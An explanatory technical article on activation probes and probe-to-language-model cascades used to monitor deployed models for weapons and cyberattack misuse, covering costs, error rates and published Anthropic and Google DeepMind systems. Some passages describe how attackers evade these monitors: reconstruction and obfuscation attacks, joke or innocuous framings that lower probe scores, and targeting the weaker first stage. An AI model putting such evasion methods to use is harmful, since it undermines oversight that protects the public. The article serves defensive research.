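# Cascaded and sequential activation monitoring of deployed language models

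## What activation monitors are and what they cost

An activation monitor is a small classifier attached to a language model. It uses the numbers the model computes internally while processing text to estimate whether the text is of an unwanted kind, such as instructions for a weapon or help with a cyberattack. Companies that offer language models to the public already train them to refuse such requests, but determined users find wordings (jailbreaks) that get around the training. A monitor provides a second safeguard. When its score is high enough, the operator can block the answer, cut it off midway, or send the case to a slower, more careful check. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, have both deployed such monitors.

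Activation monitors are attractive mainly because they cost little to run. Nearly all conversations with a popular model are innocent, but the operator has to screen every one to find the few that are not. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) warn in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking everything with a second language model of similar ability could double the cost of the service. An activation monitor adds almost nothing to the cost. Operators therefore run the monitor on all traffic and use the second model only for the conversations the monitor flags, an arrangement known as a cascade.

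### From text to activations

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with about 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), is a good example because its dimensions are public. For each incoming token, the model looks up a vector of 5,376 numbers and passes it through 62 layers in turn. Each layer brings in information from earlier tokens, a step called attention, then transforms the result and adds the output to the vector. The vector after a given layer is the token's activation at that layer. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into a probability for each of the roughly 262,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The model draws one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process with the new token. The user's prompt goes through the same layers, but the model can process all its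 tokens at once.

When a language model processes text, each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it. *Gemma explained* (Ji, 2025), a guide on Google's developer blog, compares this to reading a book, where a reader understands each word in light of the words before it. The activations for the fiftieth token depend only on the first fifty tokens, so they are final as soon as the model has computed them. A monitor can therefore score an answer while the model is still producing it, without having to go back to earlier tokens.

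### What a linear probe computes

A classifier trained on activations is called a probe, and the simplest sort is linear. It holds one weight for each number in the activation, multiplies each number by its weight, and adds up the results together with a constant:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

Here d is the width of the activation, 5,376 in the example. The total z is called a logit, and the function 1/(1 + e^−z) converts it into a probability. A logit of 0 gives 50%, a logit of 3 about 95%, and a logit of −3 about 5%. Geometrically, the weights define a direction in a space of 5,376 dimensions, and the probe measures how far the activation lies along it.

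To find the monitor's weights, developers run labelled examples of harmful and harmless text through the model, save the activations, and adjust the weights until the monitor's probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. A shortcut is to average the activations for each class and subtract one average from the other. Goodfire, which sells tools for inspecting the internals of models, reports in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) that it found a direction for reward hacking (gaming a task's scoring instead of doing the task) this way, using simple synthetic examples of code.

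A probe can use one layer or many. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) joins the activations from every layer into one vector and applies a single linear probe to it. Probes restricted to fewer layers did worse in its tests. On Gemma 3 27B, the vector would have 62 × 5,376 = 333,312 entries, and the probe would have one weight for each.

The formula gives a score for each token, but the operator needs a single decision about the whole exchange, meaning the user's input and the model's response. Averaging the scores can miss a short harmful passage in a long text. If 50 tokens of a 5,000-token exchange score +4 and the rest score −2, the average is −1.94, a probability of about 13%, because the other tokens outweigh the harmful passage. Other rules use the highest score, or the highest running average over recent tokens. These respond to short passages, but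 the chance of a false alarm grows with the length of the text.

### How a separate language model differs

The alternative to a probe is a second language model that reads the text. The operator can prompt a general-purpose model to judge the exchange, or fine-tune a smaller one to produce a harm score directly. Either model must compute its own activations at every layer for every token, whereas a probe reuses activations that the monitored model has already computed.

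A language model monitor costs more than a probe but handles a wider range of inputs. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, and they regard language models as inherently better at handling inputs unlike their training data. Probes have a different advantage, because activations may contain information that the visible text does not. Goodfire reports that its probes caught cases of reward hacking that a language model reading the written reasoning had missed, though the company sells this method. A probe's weights fit only one model's activations, so a new model needs a new probe, and only someone with access to the activations can run one.

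### Operations per token

Cunningham and colleagues compare the computation needed for a probe on Gemma 3 27B with that for a text classifier built on the smaller Gemma 3 4B. A probe on L layers of width d needs about 2Ld arithmetic operations per token, because each weight requires one multiplication and one addition. They take L = 46 and d = 4,096 for Gemma 3 27B, which gives about 377,000 operations. A pass through a language model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so the classifier's 4 billion parameters require about 8 billion operations, some 21,000 times as many as the probe.

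The dimensions in this estimate are wrong. Ji's printout of Gemma 3 27B lists 62 layers of width 5,376, as does the model's configuration file on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. The weight matrices in the printout come to about 413 million parameters per layer, or 25.6 billion across 62 layers. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the same total for the parameters outside the vocabulary table and the image encoder. With 46 layers, the total would be only 19 billion. The figure of 46 probably comes from the previous generation, since *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) lists Gemma 2 27B with 46 layers and a width of 4,608. The figure of 4,096 is the width of an intermediate step inside Gemma 3 27B's attention mechanism.

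The classifier's parameter count also needs a small correction in this comparison. According to its technical report, Gemma 3 4B has only 3.2 billion parameters outside its vocabulary table and image encoder, and these account for most of the computation on each token of text.

| Assumptions | Probe, operations per token | Classifier, operations per token | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 377,000 | 8 billion | 21,000 |
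| Correct layers and width | 667,000 | 8 billion | 12,000 |
| Same, with the smaller parameter count for the classifier | 667,000 | 6.4 billion | 9,600 |

So the published ratio is about twice as high as it should be, but the conclusion still holds by a wide margin. A probe on every layer can score a 2,000-token exchange with about 1.3 billion operations, fewer than the classifier needs for a single token. The monitored model itself needs about 51 billion operations per token, to which the classifier adds an eighth and the probe adds one part in 77,000. The probe's share is smaller in larger models, because its computation grows in proportion to the width of the layers, while the number of weights in each layer grows roughly with the square of the width. Kramár and colleagues also found a difference of more than 10,000 times when they compared their own probes with Gemini models used as classifiers.

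Besides doing the arithmetic, the operator's software has to extract activations from the running model, and someone has to label the training data. Training can also be expensive. Kramár and colleagues found that including long texts raised its cost more than tenfold because so many activations had to move through memory. These costs are mostly fixed, however, so at high volume per-token costs make up most of the total.

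The saving's importance depends on the size of the language model that the probe replaces. Goodfire, whose own product competes with this approach, calls using a second model as a judge slow and "prohibitively expensive". To show the volumes involved, it cites an investigation in which Anthropic examined 481 million transcripts. At 2,000 tokens each, a low guess, that is nearly a trillion tokens. A 4-billion-parameter classifier would need about 8 × 10²¹ operations to read them. One data-centre chip sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, a reasonable rough figure, would take about 220 days, and a few hundred chips would take less than a day. A large company could afford that. But Kimi gives the size of Kimi K3, one of the models in Goodfire's study, as 2.8 trillion parameters. A judge of that size would need up to 700 times as much computation, though less in practice, because models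 this large normally use only a fraction of their parameters on each token. For the same job, the probe would need less than half an hour on one chip, on top of running the monitored model.

### Errors when harm is rare

A monitor that takes little compute is still of little use if it is wrong too often. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, and its miss rate is the share of harmful cases that it fails to flag. Lowering the alarm threshold reduces the miss rate but raises the false positive rate. The practical effect of both rates depends on the base rate, which is the share of all traffic that is harmful.

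If 100 of 1,000,000 exchanges are harmful, a base rate of one in 10,000, a monitor with a miss rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 1% catches 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless exchanges, which makes 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If the operator refuses to answer whatever the monitor flags, it turns away about 10,000 users with legitimate questions. Developers therefore work with much lower false positive rates. Cunningham and colleagues tune most of the classifiers they compare so that they flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ordinary conversations with chatbots.

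A false positive rate also depends on the harmless traffic used to measure it. Kramár and colleagues study cyberattacks, where a harmful request can closely resemble a security engineer's everyday work, and they report separate rates for ordinary traffic and for harmless prompts that resemble attacks. A monitor with a low false positive rate on ordinary traffic may still wrongly flag many of a security engineer's requests.

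### The arithmetic of a cascade

A cascade eases the conflict between the two kinds of error because a flag from the lightweight monitor leads to a closer check instead of a refusal. In machine learning, the idea goes back to the face detector that Paul Viola and Michael Jones published in 2001, which discarded most regions of an image after a few quick tests and ran slower tests only on the rest.

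Let c₁ be the cost of running the first stage on one exchange, c₂ the cost of the second stage, and r the escalation rate, the share of traffic that the first stage passes on. Every exchange incurs c₁, and a fraction r of them incur c₂ as well. The expected cost per exchange is therefore

C = c₁ + r × c₂

The escalation rate itself depends on the first stage's errors. If the base rate is p, the first stage's miss rate is m₁ and its false positive rate is f₁, then

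r = p(1 − m₁) + (1 − p)f₁

When harm is rare, the first term is negligible and r is approximately f₁. Almost all of the operator's spending on the second stage therefore goes to examining harmless exchanges.

The cost formula agrees well with published figures. In an early all-text version of Anthropic's system, the first stage cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. The formula therefore gives a total of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the cost of running the second stage on everything. The first stage accounts for 77% of that total, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report. Putting a probe first reduces the 0.33 to almost nothing, and in Anthropic's deployed system, which escalates about 5.5% of traffic, the total falls to roughly an eighth of 0.43.

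Detection follows a stricter rule. Suppose the first stage clears everything it does not flag, and the second stage decides the rest. A harmful exchange then leads to an alarm only if both stages flag it. With m₂ as the second stage's miss rate among the harmful exchanges that reach it, the share caught is

D = (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂)

The second factor is at most 1, so D is at most 1 − m₁. The cascade can't detect more than its first stage does, however good the second stage is, because the second stage never receives what the first stage doesn't flag. This limit still holds when the first stage can raise an alarm by itself at very high scores, as in Google DeepMind's design.

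In the earlier example of a million exchanges, 100 of them harmful, the first stage escalates 95% of the harmful exchanges and 5% of the harmless ones. The second stage flags 90% of the harmful exchanges it receives and 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 999,900 |
| Escalated by the first stage | 95 | 49,995 |
| Flagged by the second stage | 85.5 | 500 |

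About 85 of the 100 harmful exchanges trigger an alarm. The first stage misses 5 and the second misses about 10, so even a perfect second stage would catch only 95. The 500 false alarms are 0.05% of harmless traffic, and roughly one alarm in seven is real. The second stage runs on 50,090 exchanges, about 5% of the total, so with a probe as the first stage, the cascade uses about a twentieth of the compute needed to run the second stage on every exchange.

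The 90% and the 1% in these results describe the second stage's performance on escalated cases, but developers often measure a classifier on general traffic. The two measurements agree only if the stages make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that the second stage wrongly flags 1% of all harmless traffic, and that the first stage also flags every one of those exchanges. Then all 9,999 false alarms survive the cascade, twenty times the figure in the table. The uncertainty is smaller for detection. If the second stage alone would catch 90 of the 100 harmful exchanges, the cascade catches between 85 and 90, depending on how much the stages' misses overlap. An operator therefore has to measure the stages together to know a cascade's false alarm rate.

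Lowering the first stage's threshold directly raises the limit on how many harmful exchanges the cascade can catch. Suppose that escalating 10% of harmless traffic instead of 5% raises the first stage's detection rate from 95% to 98%. The cascade then catches 88 harmful exchanges instead of 85 or 86, and false alarms double to about 1,000. The second stage also has to run on another 50,000 exchanges, more than 18,000 for each additional harmful one caught, though this still takes far less compute than running it on all million. Sending the second stage a random sample of cleared traffic barely improves detection. At the original 5% setting, a 1% sample adds about 9,500 runs and has about a 5% chance of including any of the 5 harmful exchanges that the first stage missed. Over months, such samples can help the operator estimate the first stage's miss rate, which the operator otherwise can't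 see.

### Fewer exchanges, or fewer tokens

The formula for C uses a fixed second-stage cost per exchange, c₂, but this cost is actually the cost per token multiplied by the number of tokens the second stage reads. An operator can therefore save by escalating fewer exchanges, which lowers r, or by having the monitor decide after fewer tokens, which lowers c₂. Because r and c₂ are multiplied together, halving both cuts the second stage's total cost to a quarter.

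A first stage that flags an exchange whenever any token scores high enough has more chances to flag a long one, so the exchanges it escalates tend to be longer than average. If they are three times as long, escalating 5% of exchanges takes as much compute as escalating 15% would at the average length.

Stopping early saves very little probe computation, but it lets the operator withhold harmful text from the user. If a 2,000-token answer turns harmful at token 300 and the monitor raises an alarm at token 340, the operator can withhold the remaining 1,660 tokens. An alarm at the end of the answer comes too late unless the operator has held back the whole answer. A monitor that has found no harm must keep scoring until the answer ends because, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, two exchanges can share a harmless opening and diverge later. If it stopped at token 100, it would miss harm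 that began at token 300. The theory of sequential tests addresses how much evidence the monitor should accumulate before raising an alarm.

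## The first cascades from probes to language models, 2025

The first published cascades from probes to language models used simpler rules than sequential tests. In June 2025, two groups each placed a probe in front of a language model, reduced the probe's token scores to a single number for each text, and used that number to choose which texts the language model read. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) looked for conversations where a model's output could have serious consequences. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic looked for prompts seeking help with biological weapons. Their study appeared on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, which carries research notes and early findings.

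Later systems at Google DeepMind and Anthropic drew on this work. Kramár and colleagues built their preferred probe for Gemini from a design by McKenzie's group, and took the idea of a moving-average probe from the Anthropic study. Anthropic's deployed successor, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, uses the same moving average and a training method closely related to another design by McKenzie's group.

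### Training a probe to recognise high stakes

A conversation can be high-stakes even when the user has no bad intentions. A patient asking about a drug overdose and a customer asking where to invest a pension both qualify, because a wrong answer could hurt them. The label therefore justifies examining a conversation more closely, but it is a poor reason to refuse it.

OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the training data. It generated pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, and a message that someone in each situation might send. In one pair, residents of a coastal town ask how to gather evidence against a chemical plant that is dumping waste, while a teacher asks how to revive interest in a school composting project. The messages vary in tone, length and style, and are in English, French, German and Hindi. GPT-4o then rated the stakes of each message from 1 to 10. The researchers discarded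 messages with middling ratings or low confidence, as well as those that a single word such as "trivial" made too easy to classify, which left about 8,000. Some verbal cues remained after filtering. For example, the phrase "minor wound" could lower a probe's score even when the danger was real.

The probes read activations from layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, Meta's open 70-billion-parameter model. McKenzie and colleagues compared six ways of turning token scores into a score for the conversation.

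| Probe | Score for the whole conversation |
|---|---|
| Mean | Average of all token scores |
| Last token | Score of the final token |
| Max | Highest token score |
| Max of rolling means | Highest average over any 40 consecutive tokens |
| Softmax | Weighted average, with weights proportional to e^(z/5) for a token score z |
| Attention | Weighted average, with weights that depend on a second learned vector |

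Under the softmax rule, a token that scores 5 points above another counts about 2.7 times as much, so high-scoring tokens have more influence but the rest of the text still matters. The softmax probe uses one vector to determine both how much a token counts and whether it points towards high or low stakes. The attention probe determines these separately. In one message, the word "jammer" pointed towards high stakes, but the attention probe put most of its weight on "research" and "purposes" and wrongly classed the message as low-stakes.

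The attention, softmax and mean probes did best, and about equally well. The max and rolling-mean probes did worse, probably because they base the score on a few tokens, while the stakes of a conversation usually depend on its whole context. This ranking doesn't hold for every task. A request for help with a cyberattack may take up a few lines of a very long prompt, and for that problem Kramár and colleagues returned to rolling means, combined with attention.

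### Accuracy against language models of several sizes

McKenzie and colleagues tested on six collections from other sources, with 6,461 conversations in total. These covered harmful requests to chatbots, conversations in which a model uses software tools, medical reports, dialogues between doctors and patients, social media posts about mental health, and multilingual prompts written to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4o labelled these too, and the researchers again dropped the ambiguous cases and kept equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes examples. When they labelled a sample by hand, they agreed with GPT-4o on 86.7% of cases and with one another on only 77.6%. Because GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, a probe can score well partly by reproducing how GPT-4o labels stakes.

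The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen high-stakes conversation scores above a randomly chosen low-stakes one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The attention probe averaged 0.916 over the six collections, compared with more than 0.99 on synthetic messages like those in its training data. The comparison models received each conversation with an instruction to classify it, and their score was the relative probability of the two possible answers. The paper's appendix gives conflicting averages for two of these models.

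| Monitor | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Attention probe | 0.916 |
| Gemma 1B, prompted | 0.713 |
| Llama 1B, prompted | 0.766 |
| Llama 8B, prompted | 0.877 or 0.916 |
| Gemma 12B, prompted | 0.908 |
| Gemma 27B, prompted | 0.945 |
| Llama 70B, prompted | 0.929 or 0.970 |

The probe did at least as well as the prompted models with 8 and 12 billion parameters, but worse than the two largest. How much worse is unclear, because the gap to the 70B model is 0.013 on one figure and 0.054 on the other. A fine-tuned Llama 8B beat the probe, but a fine-tuned Gemma 12B did not, perhaps because the researchers had not found good training settings for it.

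By the paper's estimate, the attention probe needs about 16,000 operations per token and Llama 8B about 16 billion, a ratio of a million. The ratio for the all-layer probe on Gemma 3 27B is much lower, at 21,000 as published and roughly half that with the correct dimensions. The difference is mainly because the attention probe reads only one layer.

AUROC overstates the performance of a monitor that has to work at low false positive rates. When McKenzie and colleagues allowed only 1% of low-stakes conversations to be flagged, their best probe caught about 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language model caught about 55%. They concluded that neither was suitable for use alone where a false alarm would affect a user. They suggested that a probe could serve as a first stage at a false positive rate of 20% to 40%, where it catches far more high-stakes conversations. By the cost formula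 for a cascade, the language model would then process at least 20% to 40% of all traffic, which limits the cost reduction to a factor of 2.5 to 5.

A few labelled examples from the deployment setting improve a probe considerably. McKenzie and colleagues report that adding 32 labelled conversations from the target dataset raised the average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and that adding 256 raised it above 0.97, higher than any prompted model. They did not give the fine-tuned language models the same extra data, so the comparison with them favours the probe.

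### Sending on the uncertain middle

In the cascade experiment, the probe scored every conversation, and a language model read those whose scores were closest to the median. If the budget allowed it to read 40% of conversations, it read those between the 30th and 70th percentiles. Each of these received the average of the two monitors' scores, while all other conversations kept the probe's score. The researchers also tried sending the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring conversations to the language model, but sending the middle ones worked most consistently.

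This arrangement typically matched a language model running alone while using a half to a third of the compute. The fine-tuned Llama 8B, for example, did no better reading every conversation than reading only the 40% the probe was least certain about. With the same amount of compute, the combination usually beat the language model alone. The exception was the largest monitor, the prompted Llama 70B. Adding a probe reduced the compute and kept the accuracy close, but no combination exceeded the 70B model reading everything, probably because a very good score was being averaged with a less good one. At the other end of the range, mixing in scores from the prompted Gemma 1B made the results much worse than the probe's own.

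The saving depends on the make-up of the test data. When half of all conversations are high-stakes, the median score falls near the boundary between the two groups, so the conversations around it are the uncertain ones. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, the median falls among ordinary harmless conversations. The cascade would send those to the language model and would never send it the ones with the highest scores. McKenzie and colleagues say they would not recommend this routing in a deployed system. The experiment is better evidence that a probe and a language model detect different things than it is of how much a company would save.

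### Re-using the layers of the guarded model

Anthropic wanted to reduce the cost of its earlier safeguard, which used separate language models to check conversations. Running Claude 3.5 Haiku as a filter for Claude 3.5 Sonnet added about 25% to the cost of serving Sonnet. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues asked how much of the checking had already been done by the model being monitored.

The researchers compared three kinds of monitor on models from the Claude 3 Sonnet family. Linear probes used the least compute. Separate classifiers, made by fine-tuning smaller models, came in four sizes that took about 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much compute to run as the largest model. The third kind was a hybrid that fell between these two. The researchers copied the large model's final layer, or its last few layers, and retrained only the copy to judge whether a prompt was harmful. The copy takes its input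 from the original lower layers, so it starts from what those layers have computed about the text. The original final layers still produce the answer to the user.

The study trained all the monitors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. Many of the prompts used disguises such as ciphers, other languages or known jailbreak templates. The harmful test prompts were about 4,000 dangerous questions in similar disguises, some of them new, and 2,500 prompts from people Anthropic had recruited to attack an earlier safeguard. Ordinary AUROC is a poor measure of performance at low false positive rates, so the study used a version that covers only rates from 0.1% to 10% and spaces them logarithmically, so that the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%.

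| Monitor | Assumed cost, % of the guarded model | Detection compared with separate classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.1 | Below the 0.6% classifier |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1 | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Probe after an added question | 3 | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| One retrained final layer | 4.25 | Slightly above the 25% classifier |

The compute figures for the probes and the retrained layer are illustrative, because Anthropic does not disclose its models' dimensions. The most surprising result is in the last line, where a single retrained layer slightly outperformed a complete model a quarter of the size of the original, though the margin was so small that the study elsewhere calls the two similar. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear improvement. The partly retrained models looked no better than much smaller classifiers on data resembling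 the training set, and had an advantage only on unfamiliar prompts. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues attribute this advantage to the large model underneath, whose representations carry over better to new cases.

The probe in the third line reads the activation of the last token after the system appends a question about whether the prompt contains dangerous biological information. The question leads the model to gather the relevant evidence at that token, but the model has to process the extra tokens, which is why this probe requires more compute.

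### A moving average over token scores

The mean probe did badly because a harmful passage disappears in the average of a long text. The moving-average probe uses the same weights and changes only how the scores combine. It converts each token's activation into a probability s_t between 0 and 1, and then updates a running value:

E_t = 0.5 × s_t + 0.5 × E_{t−1}

The running value starts at 0, and its maximum is the prompt's score. The newest token has a weight of one half, the one before it a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, so the last four tokens together have 94% of the weight. The system needs to store only one number between tokens.

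If harmless tokens score 0.05 and harmful ones 0.95, a single stray high score raises the running value from 0.05 to 0.50, a second in a row raises it to about 0.73, and a third to 0.84. With a threshold of 0.8, it therefore takes three consecutive high scores to trigger an alarm. In a 5,000-token prompt with a 50-token harmful passage, the running value climbs almost to 0.95, while the plain average is 0.059.

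Like other rules based on the highest score, this one raises more false alarms on longer texts. Kramár and colleagues later found that on very long inputs the probe caught nearly all attacks but flagged about 14% of harmless prompts. The weights are also trained on averages over whole prompts, and individual tokens vary much more than those averages, so the Anthropic group had to strongly limit the size of the weights to keep the token scores stable.

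### The moving-average probe as a first stage

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues always used a fully fine-tuned version of the largest model as the cascade's second stage, which takes as much compute to run as the guarded model. The first stage cleared every prompt that scored below a threshold and sent on the rest. Both the moving-average probe and the single retrained layer cut compute more than tenfold without a significant loss of accuracy. The reduction is larger than in the high-stakes study partly because only suspicious prompts reach the second stage, and partly because compute is measured only on harmless prompts, on the assumption that harmful ones are a negligible share of real traffic.

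The better first stage depends on the compute budget. If monitoring can use 10% of the guarded model's compute, the retrained layer takes up 4.25 percentage points and leaves enough to escalate 5.75% of harmless prompts. The probe leaves enough to escalate 9.9%, but it is less accurate, and the retrained layer generally did better. At a budget of 5%, the retrained layer can escalate only 0.75% of harmless prompts, which requires a threshold so high that it clears many harmful ones. The probe can still escalate 4.9%. Below 5%, the probe was the best first stage in the study.

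In some settings the cascade slightly outperformed the large classifier running on every prompt. This can happen because the probe removes some of the large classifier's false alarms. Suppose the large classifier alone would wrongly flag 100 harmless prompts, and the probe clears 40 of them. The operator can then lower the large classifier's threshold until there are 100 false alarms again, and the classifier will catch harmful prompts it used to miss. If these outnumber the harmful prompts that the probe wrongly clears, the cascade catches more harmful prompts than the large classifier alone at the same false positive rate.

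### Why probes and text monitors complement each other

Both results require the two monitors to make different mistakes. McKenzie and colleagues found that averaging the probe's score with that of a fine-tuned Gemma 1B improved the results, even though the Gemma model was less accurate than the probe. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues later measured the overlap between monitors directly by comparing how they ranked jailbreak attempts. Their probe and a separate text classifier agreed less than two text classifiers did, although all were trained on the same kind of data.

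Some of the probe's mistakes suggest a reason. The high-stakes probe flagged a message from someone who had collected a food delivery through an emergency exit, but stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted the word "emergency". A linear probe only adds up evidence along one direction, so it relies on the guarded model to have already interpreted each word in context. A language model used as a classifier has many layers that can do this interpretation, but a small one starts from a weaker understanding of the text.

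A more ambitious explanation is that activations contain information about the model's behaviour that no reading of the text could recover. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this idea by training monitors to predict whether a model had changed its answer because of a user's hint or an instruction hidden in a document. One monitor used the model's computations from the original conversation. Others used the same model's computations as it processed a paraphrase, a transcript quoted inside a single message, or the conversation with an extra instruction at the start. The original computations gave the best average results in every setting, but beat the strongest alternative by at most 0.014 AUROC. The monitors were small trainable additions to the model, not linear probes. The alternatives also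 all relied on the same model, so the experiment doesn't show what a different model would miss. It does suggest that most of the benefit comes from having a capable model process the text, which the monitored model does anyway, and only a little from information specific to the original computations.

### Real traffic and determined attackers

Neither 2025 study ran its cascade on the live traffic of a deployed model. The high-stakes collections contain real conversations, but half of them are high-stakes and the unclear cases are missing. Anthropic's harmless test set included many deliberately borderline prompts, which makes false alarms more common than in everyday use. Its monitors were also given only prompts, so they could not catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question. Real deployments also change over time. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) observes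 that researchers usually test probes on the model version they were built for, which leaves open how well a fixed probe works after the model is fine-tuned or its weights are compressed.

There is even less evidence on attacks. McKenzie and colleagues wrote roughly 100 difficult prompts by hand and found several easy ways to mislead their probe. Jokes lowered its score, as did talk of "responsible money laundering" or adding a harmful request to a plan for a holiday in Barcelona. Anthropic's 2,500 attack prompts came from skilled people, but they had been trying to defeat other classifiers on other models, and they neither had access to the probes nor knew about them. An attacker who knows about the cascade only needs to get past the probe. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned that even a slightly weaker first stage could therefore give an attacker a significant advantage, and they called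 for direct attacks on the whole system before deployment. Anthropic carried out such attacks on the successor and also ran it on production traffic.

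## Anthropic's two-stage misuse classifier

Anthropic built its cascade after its 2025 study, and it is meant to stop models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues developed three earlier designs before this one and report the compute and refusal rate of all four.

| Design | Compute (first design = 100) | Queries refused in production, % |
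|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038 |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then a language model | 3.5 | 0.050 |

The last design uses about 1/29 of the compute of the first. It refuses fewer queries than the first design but more than the two in between. According to the paper's appendix, the refusal rates were measured during each system's first week in production, but the main text says the last rate came from a month-long trial. The systems also guarded different models at different times, so a gap of 0.01 percentage points could come from the traffic rather than the design.

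### Separate input and output classifiers

The first design follows Constitutional Classifiers, a system that Anthropic published in early 2025. The constitution is a list of plain-language rules about what the model may help with. For instance, it may help with college chemistry homework but not with making banned chemicals. Developers generate synthetic training examples from the rules and fine-tune language models on them to produce two classifiers. One reads the user's prompt, and the other reads the answer as it appears, without the prompt. Anthropic reports that the system cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also increased compute use by 23.7% and the refusal rate for harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

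Attackers exploited the separation between the input and output classifiers. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a harmful question through harmless text, such as the functions of a computer program, and asks the model to assemble and answer it. The input classifier receives only harmless fragments. In an obfuscation attack, the user has the model disguise its answer, for example by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings". The output classifier then receives what looks like a recipe, because only the prompt explains the substitutions.

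Such disguises make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its score fell from the usual 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack of this type, but only to 49% under another. The losses did not reassure them much, because the large difference between the two attacks suggests that a patient attacker could find a third that lowers performance less.

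### One classifier for the whole exchange

The second design replaces both classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It first scores the prompt alone. As the model writes, the classifier scores each new batch of tokens, using all the earlier text as context. Prompt caching stores the classifier's computations on the earlier text, so it processes only the new tokens in each batch.

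When the classifier processes the prompt and answer together, it can interpret an answer about food flavorings using a prompt that defines the phrase as a code. Reconstruction attacks also become easier to detect, because the model usually has to put the fragments together in its answer, and the result tends to resemble ciphers in the classifier's training data. Cunningham and colleagues needed no new training method. They gave whole exchanges to the existing input classifier, a fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Haiku. Hired attackers then found serious weaknesses less than half as often per attempt.

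Compute rose by half because a model of Haiku's size now processed every answer, where a smaller model had done so before. Refusals on production traffic fell from 0.073% to 0.038%. Context probably helps identify harmless answers as well as harmful ones, and a single classifier has fewer chances than two to raise a false alarm. The researchers had set thresholds for both designs to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, so both triggered less often on Anthropic's own traffic than on those public conversations.

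### The bill for a cascade of language models

To reduce compute, Cunningham and colleagues ran two exchange classifiers in series. The first was an internal model about a third as large as the second, and it used about a third as much compute. They set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal collections, which meant it escalated about 10% of traffic. The second was a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, again with a threshold that would refuse 0.1% of WildChat if it ran alone.

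By the cost formula for a cascade, this arrangement costs 0.433 times as much as running the second stage on all traffic. If S is the cost of doing that, on the scale where the first design costs 100, the published total gives

0.433 × S = 27.8

so S is about 64. The first stage accounts for 21.4 of the total, or 77%, and the second for 6.4. A smaller second stage would therefore have saved little. Even a free one would have left a bill of 21.4, and halving the escalation rate would have saved only 3.2. Nearly all the remaining waste was in a language model reading ordinary conversations in order to pass them.

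A probe does that job with almost no compute. Using a probe as the first stage removes the 21.4 and leaves 6.4. If the probe also escalates 5.5% of traffic instead of 10%, the total falls to 0.055 × 64 = 3.5, the figure in the last row of the table. The eightfold reduction between the last two designs therefore combines a factor of 4.3 from replacing the first stage with a factor of 1.8 from escalating less traffic.

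Much of the progress came from a newer model and more efficient software, not from cascades. The older exchange classifier cost 150, and by this calculation Haiku 4.5 did the same work for 64 (the value of S). Cunningham and colleagues report a larger gain, a factor of three, which would make S equal to 50 and the cascade's total 21.7. The published numbers are round and don't fit together exactly.

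### Training a probe to judge unfinished answers

A probe in this position has to give a usable score at every token, since the model is still writing the answer. But each training label covers a whole exchange, with y = 1 if it is harmful and y = 0 if it is not, and doesn't mark where the harm begins.

The probe would overestimate the probability of harm in many ordinary conversations if it were trained in the obvious way, with each token given its exchange's label. This training minimises the average cross-entropy loss across tokens. If p is the probe's probability of harm, the loss for a token is −ln p when its label is harmful and −ln(1 − p) when it is harmless. When two exchanges begin identically and only one later turns harmful, each token of the shared opening is labelled harmful in one exchange and harmless in the other. The loss on those tokens is lowest when p is 50%, although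 the opening is entirely harmless.

Cunningham and colleagues made two changes. The first is to average the logits over the latest 16 tokens before computing any loss:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−15}) / 16

If ordinary tokens score −4 and one odd token scores +20, the average rises only to −2.5, a probability of about 8%. Without the averaging, that one token would be enough to block the answer. The averaging delays detection slightly, because after ordinary text it takes eight consecutive harmful tokens scoring +4 to raise the average from −4 to 0.

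The second change gives each position its own weight in the loss:

w_t = e^(z̄_t/τ) / Σ_s e^(z̄_s/τ)

Loss = Σ_t w_t × ℓ(y, z̄_t)

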